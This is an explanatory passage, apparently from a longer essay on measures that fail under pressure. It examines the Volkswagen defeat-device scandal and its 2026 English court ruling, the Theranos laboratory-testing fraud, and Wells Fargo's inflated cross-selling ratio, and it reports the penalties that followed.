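The word "potential" matters too, because a carmaker can leave such code in the firmware but switch it off, as Volkswagen apparently did in some Amarok pick-ups in 2013. The program could automatically check for one effect, a change in exhaust recirculation. It found 268 images in which the acoustic condition could change the recirculation settings, and in 247 of these the stored values differed between the two modes. The figure of 247 is a lower bound for one subsystem, but it is the firmest number in the survey. The newest refinement, the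 steering-wheel check, appeared in Passat firmware dated December 2014, after California's regulator had begun to investigate.

### How road tests exposed the gap

The investigation began after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The university published its results in March 2014. Some Volkswagens had emitted far more NOx on the road than during the official test cycles on a dynamometer.

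That gap did not prove fraud, because a car can also pollute more on the road if a part is faulty or if hills and hard acceleration push the engine harder than the test does. Volkswagen's employees exploited this uncertainty for more than 18 months. As the California Air Resources Board (CARB), working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked the company increasingly specific questions, employees used data and presentations to attribute the excess emissions to innocent technical faults.

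On 18 September 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation covering cars with 2-litre engines. A second notice on 2 November covered some 3-litre models, which emitted up to nine times the limit. Later that month Volkswagen told the EPA that every 3-litre diesel it had sold in the United States since 2009 had a defeat device.

### Penalties and deaths

In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. Earlier settlements over the cars and their pollution were worth $14.7 billion for the 2-litre models and $1 billion for the 3-litre ones, bringing the American total to about $20 billion. By July 2026 the company had paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

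Individuals went to prison in this case, unlike in the Boeing case. A federal grand jury indicted six executives and employees in January 2017. James Liang, an engineer whom prosecutors had charged separately, received a 40-month sentence that August. Oliver Schmidt, one of the six and the former head of Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty and received seven years in December. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced Hadler to four and a half years.

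Nobody can identify the individuals this pollution killed, so estimates of the harm depend on models. *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health* (Barrett et al., 2015) multiplied the excess emissions measured on the road by the number of cars and the distance they travelled. It then used a model of atmospheric chemistry to calculate how much additional ozone and fine particles people would breathe, and applied death rates from earlier health studies. It estimated that the affected cars in the United States caused 59 early deaths between 2008 and 2015, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150. The interval is wide because every step is uncertain. Diesel cars are far more common in Europe, and *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles in Germany* (Chossière et al., 2017), using similar methods, attributed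 about 1,200 early deaths across Europe to the cars the group had sold in Germany alone.

### Recognising a test and suiting one

Volkswagen's device lowered emissions in the laboratory test but not on the road, and it was fraud. But a car can also do well in the laboratory and badly on the road without software that detects a test, and such cases are harder to judge.

The Fiat 500X had a simpler arrangement, which Contag and colleagues believe they were the first to identify publicly. Its firmware had two schedules for clearing the NOx trap, labelled "homologation" (the official approval of a vehicle) and "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a cleaning only during the first 1,600 seconds, or nearly 27 minutes, after the engine started. After that only the real driving schedule applied, and the car cleaned its trap less often. The software did not check speed or distance.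 Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. That may have been literally true, since a timer does not detect a test, but the time limit and the "homologation" label still need an explanation.

"Thermal windows" are further along the scale. These settings reduce exhaust recirculation when the air outside is cold or very hot. Engineers use them because, in the wrong conditions, soot and sticky deposits can build up in the recirculation system, jam its valve and make the engine stall. Laboratory tests take place at a comfortable temperature inside the window, so the reduced recirculation does not worsen the test result.

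*Catching defeat devices* (ICCT, 2019) tried to detect such settings by testing alone, varying one condition at a time on two diesel versions of the Mercedes C-Class. Both recirculation and the urea system became less effective at around 12°C, and the urea system also weakened with time, distance or the amount of urea used since the engine started. In the worst combination, NOx reached 20 times the limit. Such tests can find the temperature at which a car becomes dirtier, but they cannot establish whether an engineer chose that temperature to protect a valve or to save fuel, which can determine whether the setting is legal.

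### The High Court's definition

European law defines a defeat device as any design element that senses temperature, speed or another parameter in order to change how the emission controls operate, and that makes them less effective in conditions reasonably expected in "normal vehicle operation and use". The law allows exceptions, such as when a device protects the engine from damage.

Volkswagen's own software was easy to classify as a defeat device. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had called it one in letters to the company in 2015, and in April 2020 the English High Court noted those letters and agreed (High Court, 2020). The judge called some of Volkswagen's defences "hopeless", according to Autovista24's *UK High Court rules VW did install ‘defeat devices’*. The company settled the litigation in 2022.

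About 1.6 million owners then brought claims in England against many manufacturers. They alleged around 40 kinds of device, none identical to Volkswagen's. About seven allegedly recognised a test, while the rest were said simply to make the emissions controls work better in the test than outside it. The trial began in October 2025 and used 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan.

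Both sides took positions that Cockerill thought extreme. On the claimants' reading, a car that briefly reduced recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10°C would contain a prohibited device, as would nearly every diesel of the period. Some manufacturers' arguments came close to giving them what she called "carte blanche" as long as a car passed the test. Others argued that a regulator should weigh extra NOx against reductions in carbon dioxide and other pollutants.

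In her judgment of 10 July 2026, Cockerill held that a system is a defeat device only if it senses one or more parameters of the test, including its boundaries, and its purpose is to make the emissions controls work better when it senses a test than in other driving. A difference between laboratory and road performance is not enough on its own. The High Court's summary of the ruling, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), records that both sides agreed the law of the time did not require these cars to meet the test's limits outside the test. Legislators had set the target for the laboratory result and relied on a ban on defeat devices to limit emissions in other driving.

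She dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, and upheld one against Mercedes and one against Peugeot-Citroën. *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others* (Constable, 2026), a later ruling by the judge managing the next stage, explains how the two devices worked. The Mercedes function controlled engine coolant temperature. It operated at the air temperatures, oil temperatures and pressures that occur in the NEDC, and a timer kept it running slightly longer than the test. Mercedes' expert had no credible explanation for this, and the company had removed the function in a software update.

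The Peugeot-Citroën function split the main injection of fuel in two. Seven conditions had to hold before it started, and they all coincided with the most demanding part of the NEDC's motorway phase. It ran for one second in a road test. Cockerill accepted that its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still counted it as a defeat device because its design gave the greatest benefit in the NEDC. On her reading, a court can infer a device's purpose from how it operates, without needing an incriminating email.

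The two findings also show how little this definition depends on the harm done. According to Leigh Day (2026), one of the claimants' law firms, the judge was not persuaded that the Mercedes device made any practical difference to NOx emissions in the car she examined. But a setting that greatly increases pollution on a cold morning can be lawful if nobody designed it around the test.

### The dispute with European case law

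Courts in the EU have been stricter. A December 2020 decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union, known as *CLCV*, bound Cockerill because it came just before the Brexit transition ended. She declined to follow parts of later decisions, above all *GSMB Invest* of 2022. In that case the court held that a thermal window allowing full recirculation only between 15 and 33°C could be a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather.

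*Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026), by One Essex Court, a barristers' chambers whose members represented several manufacturers, sets out the judge's reasons. She thought the European court had relied on a factual mistake in the question put to it, had reasoned badly, and had much less technical evidence than she heard in a trial of more than 13 weeks. She admitted that the legislation was hard to interpret, but called her reading "the only workable solution".

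Leigh Day replied that Britain would become the only significant place in Europe where manufacturers were free to build and sell cars with these devices. That probably overstates the effect on new cars, which face tests very different from those of 2009 to 2016, but it fairly describes what the ruling means for owners of older cars.

Cockerill also said what she would have decided under the broader reading. On that basis, according to Constable's list, the claimants would have proved one of ten alleged devices in the Mercedes cars, three of six in the Peugeot-Citroëns, and four of eight each for Renault and Nissan. *Judgment handed down in Diesel Emissions litigation* (2026), from Brick Court Chambers, whose members defended Mercedes, stresses that nine of the ten groups of allegations against the company failed on either reading. The claimants calculate that 12 of the 20 sample cars would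 have contained an unlawful device. Both can be right, because a car counts towards the claimants' total if even one of the allegations against it succeeds.

The broader reading would not have made every car illegal either, because Cockerill would have limited "normal" driving to temperatures between 3 and 30°C and altitudes up to about 600 metres, with the engine at no more than 95% of its range. Those limits would already have excluded the claimants' example at −10°C, which weakens the argument that only a purpose-based test is workable. The strongest remaining reason for her reading is the difficulty of proof. She found that no method of isolating one setting's effect on NOx was entirely satisfactory, even with months of expert evidence.

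On 8 October 2026 Cockerill refused the claimants permission to appeal, so they must ask the Court of Appeal directly (Claims Journal, *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). Their lawyers intend to do so (Leigh Day, *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment*, 2026). After the judgment, Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën's owner, Stellantis, were also considering appeals (Clifford Chance, *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation*, 2026).

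In August, Constable had postponed the trial on compensation for all the manufacturers except Mercedes. Mercedes argues that its customers lost nothing and that it owes them nothing (Law360, *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). The carmakers have asked for more than £120 million towards their legal costs, and the claimants warned that their insurance might not cover it (Law360, *Carmakers Seek £120M In Interim Costs After Dieselgate Win*).

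### Taking the test onto the road

Regulators responded by changing the tests. A week after its first notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance tests. The American settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the company.

The EU went further and made a road test part of approval. New models have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as a laboratory one since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. Portable instruments measure the car's emissions during 90 to 120 minutes of town, country and motorway driving on public roads. Because traffic and route vary, a carmaker can no longer store the exact course of the test as a curve in the software. At first the EU allowed a car to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road.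 It later lowered the factor to 1.43, keeping the remaining margin to allow for errors in the portable instruments.

The road test, too, is valid only within set ranges of temperature and altitude, so engineers still know which conditions it doesn't cover. Its temperature range is much wider than a laboratory's 20 to 22°C, however.

Roadside sensors, which play no part in approval, provide better evidence on whether the gap has narrowed. They measure the exhaust of passing cars without any signal to the driver or the car's software. The TRUE Initiative, which the ICCT helped to found, has used them in several European cities and found much lower NOx from diesels approved under the road-test rules than from earlier Euro 5 and Euro 6 models. Those older cars are still on the road, and most of them were approved on the laboratory test alone.

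## Theranos and the checks on laboratory accuracy

Theranos was a Californian company that sold blood tests using a few drops from a fingertip instead of tubes drawn from a vein. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and was its chief executive until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her partner for most of that time, joined in 2009, later became president, and oversaw the laboratory that tested patients' blood. In autumn 2013 the company began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies. Volkswagen's cars ran differently during a test, while Theranos, according to one of its own laboratory directors, ran patients' blood on one machine and the samples used to check the laboratory on another.

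The real goal was an accurate result from a very small sample. Patients cannot check a vitamin D reading, and a doctor will notice a wrong one only if it conflicts with other evidence. Everyone outside the company therefore depended on proxies. American regulation supplies two. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the laboratory samples of known content. In quality control, staff run known samples before they run patients' blood. Investors and business partners also relied on looser proxies, such as demonstrations, reports that drug companies appeared to have endorsed, and the money and famous people the company had attracted.

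### Which machine ran which test

Nguyen (2025) summarised the evidence from two criminal trials in *USA v. Holmes*, an amended opinion of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Theranos built a small analyser called the Edison, the only device of its own that it used on patients' samples. The company developed 300 small-sample tests, but only twelve ran on the Edison. The Edison tests with quality-control failures included vitamin D, vitamin B12, the hormone prolactin and PSA, a marker for prostate cancer, according to BioPharma Dive.

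Theranos tested the other finger-prick samples on commercial analysers that it had modified. It ran general chemistry tests on other manufacturers' machines, and tested some patients' samples on machines it had not altered. Fortune (2016) reported that only the laboratory in Newark, California, had the company's own devices. A second laboratory, in Scottsdale, Arizona, used conventional equipment and tested only blood from veins.

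Holmes and Balwani wanted to run as many tests as possible on the Edison, and they pressed laboratory staff to move tests onto it even though the staff doubted its accuracy. The number of tests on the device served as an internal target, and meeting it did not help patients.

### How a laboratory can pass proficiency testing

In proficiency testing, a laboratory analyses samples without knowing what they contain, and the organiser grades its results against an acceptable range. The range usually comes from a peer group of laboratories that use the same instrument. Federal rules require staff to handle the samples exactly as they handle patients' blood, and a laboratory that keeps failing can lose permission to run the test. The measure is sound because the laboratory cannot look up the answers or grade its own results.

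A laboratory can pass proficiency testing honestly while getting one sample in five wrong, because the passing score is 80%. The samples also arrive ready to analyse, so the test does not cover how staff collect blood, and even a perfect score would not reveal problems caused by finger pricks. Adam Rosendorff, a former Theranos laboratory director, testified that red blood cells burst more often in blood from a fingertip than in blood from a vein, and that their contents can interfere with the reading.

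More seriously, Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, testified that Theranos ran its proficiency samples on commercial machines but patients' samples on its own machines. When staff ran the same tests on both kinds of machine, he saw "large differences", although he said only an expert would recognise them as large. Rosendorff had also worried that managers were unwilling to carry out proficiency testing as the regulations required.

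The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, found a different weakness in a 2014 round of tests for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to diagnose heart attacks. According to CMS's letter to the company, *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), Theranos said that no peer data existed for its analyser, a commercial Siemens model. CMS replied that Theranos should then have compared its values with those of all participants, and by that standard four of its five values were unacceptable. It appeared to CMS that the laboratory had looked through the averages of every other group to come up with its own range.

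FDAnews' *CMS Rebukes Theranos for Deficiencies at California Laboratory* reported the company's partial defense that CMS had made no findings on the alleged cheating in proficiency tests. Ordinary grading also fits the Edison badly, because a device that only one laboratory owns has no peer group. That is a reason to devise another check for the Edison, but a commercial machine's score does not measure the accuracy of the Edison's results.

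### What quality control found

Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight from college, explained quality control to the jury. Staff tested a sample of known concentration on each device and checked that the reading fell within an acceptable range. If a device failed, they did not use it to test patients. But Cheung saw failures so often, across so many tests, that switching devices did not reassure her. She put the failure rate at about one in four.

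Arithmetic supports her worry. Suppose that an unreliable device fails a check one time in four by chance. If staff switch to an identical device after a failure, both will fail only one time in sixteen, so staff can nearly always find one that passes. The pass then depends a good deal on luck, and the device may still give the next patient a wrong result. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional variant, and it requires no dishonesty. At Holmes's trial, Cheung also described staff deleting outlying readings so that a quality-control run would pass. Deletion is worse than switching because it removes the scatter that the check is supposed to detect.

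Inspectors later confirmed the failures from the company's own records. In October 2014, 29% of quality-control results on its devices fell outside the range Theranos considered acceptable, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Federal inspection finds Theranos devices often failed its own quality tests*. In January 2015, the coefficient of variation for vitamin B12 on the Edison ranged from 34.3% to 48.5%. This coefficient is the typical spread of repeated readings as a percentage of their average. If the true value is 400 and the coefficient is 40%, about one reading in three will fall below 240 or above 560, assuming the errors follow a bell curve.

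Until 15 May 2014, the laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison. Theranos told CMS that it had run checks before then, and its data confirmed this. But CMS could not find out how many checks staff had been required to run, how often, or what counted as a pass.

Its first plan for dealing with unreliable results was also lenient. The company took quality-control readings in batches of ten and proposed to void patients' results only from periods when the coefficient of variation exceeded 30%.

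### Demonstrations, logos and money

Theranos staged demonstrations in which its device appeared to test the blood of investors and other important guests. The device ran a "null protocol", a program that did no analysis, and staff secretly tested some of the samples on commercial machines.

Holmes admitted putting the logos of Pfizer, GlaxoSmithKline and Schering-Plough on reports that praised the technology. She told Walgreens that the reports were the companies' independent validation. Representatives of the three companies testified that the companies had neither validated the technology nor authorised the use of their logos. The apparent endorsement of large outside companies had mattered to investors.

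Theranos had a real partnership with Walgreens, but Holmes and Balwani told investors that it was expanding when it was shrinking. Walgreens reduced the number of stores that would offer the service partly because staff were drawing so many blood samples from veins. The share of samples drawn this way was a better measure than any demonstration of whether Theranos was delivering what it had promised Walgreens.

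Theranos was valued at $9 billion at its peak (Adams, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*). Its shares were not publicly traded, so sceptics could not bet against them, and the price depended on what a few buyers believed. Much of their information came from the company. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had claimed $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. The company's controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $149 million over the two years.

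### The inspection

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation exposed the laboratory's problems in late 2015. CMS inspected the Newark laboratory that autumn, finishing its on-site work on 20 November. The Ninth Circuit describes the visit as unannounced, but Theranos called it "scheduled" in a public statement and argued that the findings did not reflect the laboratory's current state.

In January 2016 CMS told Theranos that its failures in haematology, the testing of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy". It also found major failures in the laboratory's analytic systems and in the roles of director, technical supervisor and testing staff. Many of the haematology findings concerned commercial instruments, which evidently did not guarantee good results even though they were well tested. For example, the laboratory could not produce calibration records for its blood-count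 analysers. Groden (2016) reported in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality* that 81 patients received haematology results without adequate quality control over six months.

Theranos sent CMS a response in February, and CMS rejected it. Several exhibits the company cited were missing or empty. The laboratory director appeared to have signed a blank form meant for recording whether a test method worked. One quality-control log recorded that staff finished checking material on 14 January, although the material arrived on 18 January, and a reviewer had passed the entry without comment. These forms were meant to prove that staff had done the checks, so the laboratory was treating even its records of checks as paperwork to complete for its own sake.

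CMS proposed revoking the laboratory's certificate and banning Holmes from the testing business for at least two years, according to FDAnews' *Theranos Rescinds Two Years' Worth of Blood-Test Results*. CMS imposed both penalties in July 2016.

### An outside comparison

In July 2015, a few months before the inspection, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues tested the Theranos service from the customer's side. They recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, Arizona, and compared 22 common tests from Theranos, which took blood by finger prick, with the same tests from two large conventional laboratory companies, Quest and LabCorp, which took it from a vein. They published the results in March 2016 as *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, while Theranos and CMS were arguing.

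Theranos flagged results as outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the two conventional laboratories did. Results varied significantly between the companies on 15 of the 22 tests. Theranos's results for cholesterol and other blood fats were not equivalent to those of the conventional laboratories. Kidd and colleagues warned that such differences could change how doctors interpret results and what care patients receive.

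Nobody knew the volunteers' true values, so these rates measure disagreement rather than error and cannot show which company was right about any one result. The time of collection also affected the readings. Still, 60 healthy people would not be expected to have so many more abnormal results at one company than at the others. Cholesterol is a general chemistry test, so the blood-fat results probably reflect Theranos's use of commercial analysers rather than the Edison. The study had an advantage over proficiency testing because the volunteers gave blood at retail outlets like other customers, so the laboratory had no obvious way to pick out their samples and send them to a better machine.

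### Voided results and patients

Holmes hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director in March 2016 to deal with the inspection findings. Das reviewed the Edison's quality-control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that the device was "unsuitable for clinical use". The laboratory's own assessment found that every test it had reported from the device might have affected patients. When Das told Holmes that the machines seemed never to have worked, she blamed the way the laboratory had run its controls.

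Theranos then voided every Edison result from those two years. Holmes later argued that the company did so voluntarily, out of caution, but the trial judge implicitly found that it was not voluntary. A patient whose result is voided learns only that the number was unreliable, perhaps long after acting on it. Some patients may not have learned even that. *We Just Learned a Lot More About How Badly Theranos Labs Screwed* (Mukherjee, 2017) reports that a later inspection found the company had not made sure it notified everyone affected.

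The trials documented harm to a few people in detail. One woman testified that a Theranos test had come back positive for HIV, and two later tests showed that she did not have it. Another received incorrect results about her pregnancy. No one knows how many patients were misled by wrong results, and most would have had no reason to suspect an error.

### The fraud cases

In March 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought a civil case accusing Theranos, Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million through false statements. The company and Holmes settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Holmes paid a $500,000 penalty, gave up voting control and accepted a ten-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. Balwani contested the case.

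A grand jury charged Holmes and Balwani with defrauding investors and patients. The judge separated their trials. Holmes's began in 2021 and Balwani's in 2022, and each lasted nearly four months.

| Count | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 3, 4, 5 | Wire fraud against investors who bought shares in late 2013 | Jury could not agree | Guilty |
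| 6, 7, 8 | Wire fraud against investors who bought shares in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud against a patient | Prosecutors dropped the charge | Guilty |
| 10, 11, 12 | Wire fraud against patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

Holmes's acquittal on the patient counts does not mean the tests were accurate. Those charges required proof that she had schemed to defraud patients, who knew the company mainly through its advertising. Balwani ran the laboratory, and the evidence tied him to the inaccurate results and to buying advertisements in Arizona.

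Holmes received 135 months in prison and Balwani 155. The judge also ordered them to repay $452 million, $397 million of it to twelve investors and the rest to Walgreens and the supermarket chain Safeway.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions and sentences, and the repayment order, on 24 February 2025. It agreed that former laboratory directors had given expert opinions while testifying as ordinary witnesses, but held that this had not affected the verdicts, partly because other employees had described the same faults. In Holmes's case, it added that prosecutors had offered evidence of many lies unrelated to accuracy. On 22 December 2025 the court amended its opinion and refused to rehear the case. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

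On 26 March 2026 the trial judge, Edward Davila, cut Elizabeth Holmes's sentence by a year to ten and a quarter years under a new guideline for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Davila held that hardship depends on each victim's circumstances, and the investors had declared when they bought their shares that they could afford to lose everything. The government objected that Holmes had not accepted responsibility and was advising her current partner's diagnostics start-up, but Davila thought her notoriety would make a second fraud difficult.

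She has also asked President Trump for early release, and the request was still pending in September 2026. She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas on 23 August 2027, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026), though the Bureau of Prisons would not confirm the plan to Adams.

### Goodhart's law or simple fraud

Theranos arguably does not belong on a list of measures that failed under pressure. Goodhart's law applies only when a real regularity breaks down. A drug company's validation is good evidence that a device works, and Theranos did not change that, because the validations it claimed did not exist. Forging a report or inventing revenue changes only what other people believe about the measure. The same is true of the staged demonstrations, and of the valuation to the extent that it rested on such claims.

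Quality control also does not fit the pattern well, because it still tracked the real goal. Repeated attempts and deleted readings may have weakened it, but it still produced failures often enough to alarm a recent graduate. Holmes and Balwani dismissed the warnings.

The argument for including Theranos rests on proficiency testing. Permission to test patients depended on the results, which made them a target. If Pandori's account is right, the laboratory earned genuine scores by analysing the samples on machines other than the ones patients depended on. The scores could then stay good however badly the Edison performed. This is detachment, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms a causal failure, because choosing a better machine for the samples improved the score without improving patients' results. The practice may also have been deceptive, but a measure can detach through deception, as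 happened with Volkswagen's software.

Proficiency testing therefore seems to be the one proxy at Theranos that stopped reflecting laboratory accuracy under pressure, rather than being faked. The evidence is weaker than in the Volkswagen case, because it consists largely of testimony from former laboratory directors and CMS made no finding of cheating. The failure of proficiency testing also explains only a small part of what happened. Holmes was convicted of defrauding investors, which she could have done in an industry without proficiency tests.

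## Wells Fargo and the number of products per household

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, told investors how many products the average customer household held. It calculated this figure every quarter from its own account records, which included accounts that employees had opened without customers' knowledge and accounts that customers had agreed to but never used.

Cross-selling means selling more products to existing customers. According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors prepared with an outside law firm, the bank's emphasis on cross-selling came from Norwest, which merged with Wells Fargo in 1998. Norwest's Richard Kovacevich had started a programme called "GR-8", a pun on "great" and the goal of eight products per household. The real goal was a lasting relationship in which customers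 got the services they needed and the bank earned money by providing them. The cross-sell metric measured the ratio of products to households.

The number of products per household was once a reasonable guide to the bank's relationship with its customers. A household that keeps its current account, savings, credit card and mortgage at one bank probably trusts it and would find it a nuisance to leave. The bank also avoids the cost of finding a new customer for each sale. But this reasoning holds only if customers choose the products themselves.

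Investors cared about the ratio because the profit from a customer relationship accumulates over years, while a count of products is available every quarter. The US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose statement of facts the bank admitted in February 2020, records that Wells Fargo published the ratio from at least 2000 until the third quarter of 2016. The bank called cross-selling "the foundation of our business model" and presented the ratio's steady growth as proof that the strategy worked. It also assured investors that its selling was "needs-based".

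### How an unused account raises the ratio

Suppose a branch serves 1,000 households that hold 6,000 products in total, a ratio of 6.0. The staff then open 500 savings accounts for these households that nobody uses, and the ratio rises to 6.5. No customer is better off, and the bank earns almost nothing from the empty accounts. It may even lose money, because it has to set them up and maintain them.

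Suppose the branch instead attracts 100 new households, each of which opens one current account and uses it every day. The branch now has 6,100 products and 1,100 households, so its ratio falls to about 5.5, although it has gained 100 real customers.

The 500 accounts are a causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, and their effect on the ratio is temporary. Wells Fargo generally closed an account within 60 to 90 days if nobody put money into it, which removed it from the ratio. To stay at 6.5 for a year, the branch would have to open roughly another 500 accounts every quarter. Unused debit cards and online bill payment could stay in the count for up to four years.

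Two findings about the ratio seem to conflict, probably because one covers only suspected fake accounts and the other also covers products that customers didn't use. Consultants working for the directors recalculated the ratio without the unfunded accounts, suspiciously funded accounts and potentially unauthorised credit cards that an earlier review had identified. Removing these lowered the ratio by no more than 0.04 in any quarter from May 2011 to July 2015. But the US Department of Justice describes the effect of unused and unauthorised products on the ratio as substantial. In 2015, executives at the bank recognised that customers had not used up to 10% of the counted products during the previous year. With a ratio of about 6, that is up to 0.6 of a product per household. The fake accounts that made the scandal famous therefore hardly affected the published ratio, while unused products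 affected it much more.

The growth in 2013 is the clearest evidence that the ratio had become detached from the real goal. The ratio rose by 0.11 that year, and the bank announced record cross-selling. Of that rise, 0.04 came from starting to count existing accounts for sending money abroad, a change the bank did not disclose to investors. The rest came from an increase in products that had been inactive for at least a year.

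### From the company's plan to the branch counter

Carrie Tolstedt ran the Community Bank, Wells Fargo's branch division, from 2007 to 2016. She and Matthew Raphaelson, its head of strategic planning, were responsible for the annual sales goals. Managers often called these goals "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. The division passed the goals down to regions and then to branches, and at each level it ranked people by how close they came to meeting them.

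Much of the pressure came from daily reporting. A report called the "Motivator" ranked managers down to the district level, and witnesses told the directors' lawyers that some managers "lived and died by" it. Scorecards, updated daily, let any employee or manager compare sales with the plan. In August 2007, when Los Angeles had reached 99% of one of its goals, its regional president emailed her team, "I hate numbers that start with 9!" Five years later she wrote that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good, and apologised for promoting them.

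Every January the bank raised the daily targets in a campaign called "Jump into January". Bankers listed friends and relatives to approach, and often held back accounts that customers had requested in December so that the accounts would count in the new year. In Los Angeles, district managers in costume formed two lines, and each manager ran between them to a whiteboard to report the number of sales. The Arizona region added "Fly into February" and "March into March". It rose from last to first in the regional rankings within two years, and Tolstedt had its leader, Pam Conboy, teach her methods to other regions.

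Employees could also earn bonuses for sales, though small ones. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. Thirteen sales a day add up to about 800 in a quarter, so the larger bonus was worth roughly a dollar a sale. Sales made up a third of the bonus requirements for district managers, and usually 20 to 25% for more senior ones. A marketing manager wrote in 2012 that, despite the bank's talk of customer needs, employees were hearing that "Solutions" (the bank's word for products) "continue to be king and everything else falls below that". Staff neglected the rest of the job, as economic theory would predict when pay rewards some tasks more than others.

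Fear of a bad review or dismissal seems to have mattered more than the bonus. After 2010 the bank tied performance ratings to sales, so a banker who missed the goals risked a bad review as well as the loss of a bonus. Many employees believed they would lose their jobs. Witnesses said some did, although the directors could not establish how many. The directors' lawyers examined 1,341 files on people who had left after investigations and found that employees often blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses. People accused of misconduct have a reason to blame pressure, but their explanation is easier to believe because the bonus was only a dollar a sale.

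By about 2010, many in the division thought nobody could meet the plans by selling products customers would use. Most households already had the basic products, and new rules had made some accounts less profitable. Each year's goal also started from the previous year's sales, including the useless accounts, so employees had to open even more of them to show growth. The case resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, because the ratio had indicated customer loyalty when households held fewer products, and the bank was pushing it beyond that range.

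### What employees did to meet their goals

Staff called most of these practices "gaming". Some were legal, but many were crimes. The US Department of Justice and the directors describe the following:

- Employees opened current accounts, savings accounts and credit cards in customers' names without permission, sometimes forging signatures.
- They issued debit cards and created PINs for them, often because a PIN allowed them to set up online banking, which also earned credit.
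- They persuaded customers to make a small "token" bill payment, since a bill-payment service counted only after its first use.
- They sold customers second and third accounts that they knew the customers did not need. Other accounts went to relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24.
- They replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses with false ones, so that the bank could not ask customers about an account or survey them about the service.

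Changing customers' contact details defeated the bank's customer surveys. The surveys were one of two paired measures, which should catch the harm done by chasing the main measure, in this case sales counts. The other was the funding rate, the share of new current and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum, which the bank used to measure account quality. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to meet.

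The funding rate was an accurate warning sign, but it also became a target. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if their rate was below 85%. Conboy told one district manager to keep branches above a guideline of 87.5%, and reminded the manager of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. Bankers also could not claim credit for a sale until the customer had funded the new account. Some therefore moved money from a customer's existing account into an unauthorised one, or put in their own money and withdrew it again. The bank called this "simulated funding".

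The funding rate recovered after 2013 and exceeded 95% by 2016. Simulated funding probably does not explain this improvement, because the number of suspicious accounts fell steadily between late 2013 and July 2015.

### Counting the unauthorised accounts

No one knows exactly how many accounts were unauthorised. When the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, the estimate was about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit cards (*One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017). In August 2017 the bank raised its estimate from 2.1 million to 3.5 million after a review of more than 165 million accounts (*Wells Fargo’s estimate for unauthorized accounts jumps 67%, to 3.5 million*, Los Angeles Times, 2017).

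In its announcement, Wells Fargo gave two causes for the increase. A refined method raised the figure for the original period, May 2011 to July 2015, to 2.55 million. Extending the review back to January 2009 and forward to September 2016 added another 981,000. About two thirds of the increase therefore came from reviewing more years rather than from accounts missed in the first review.

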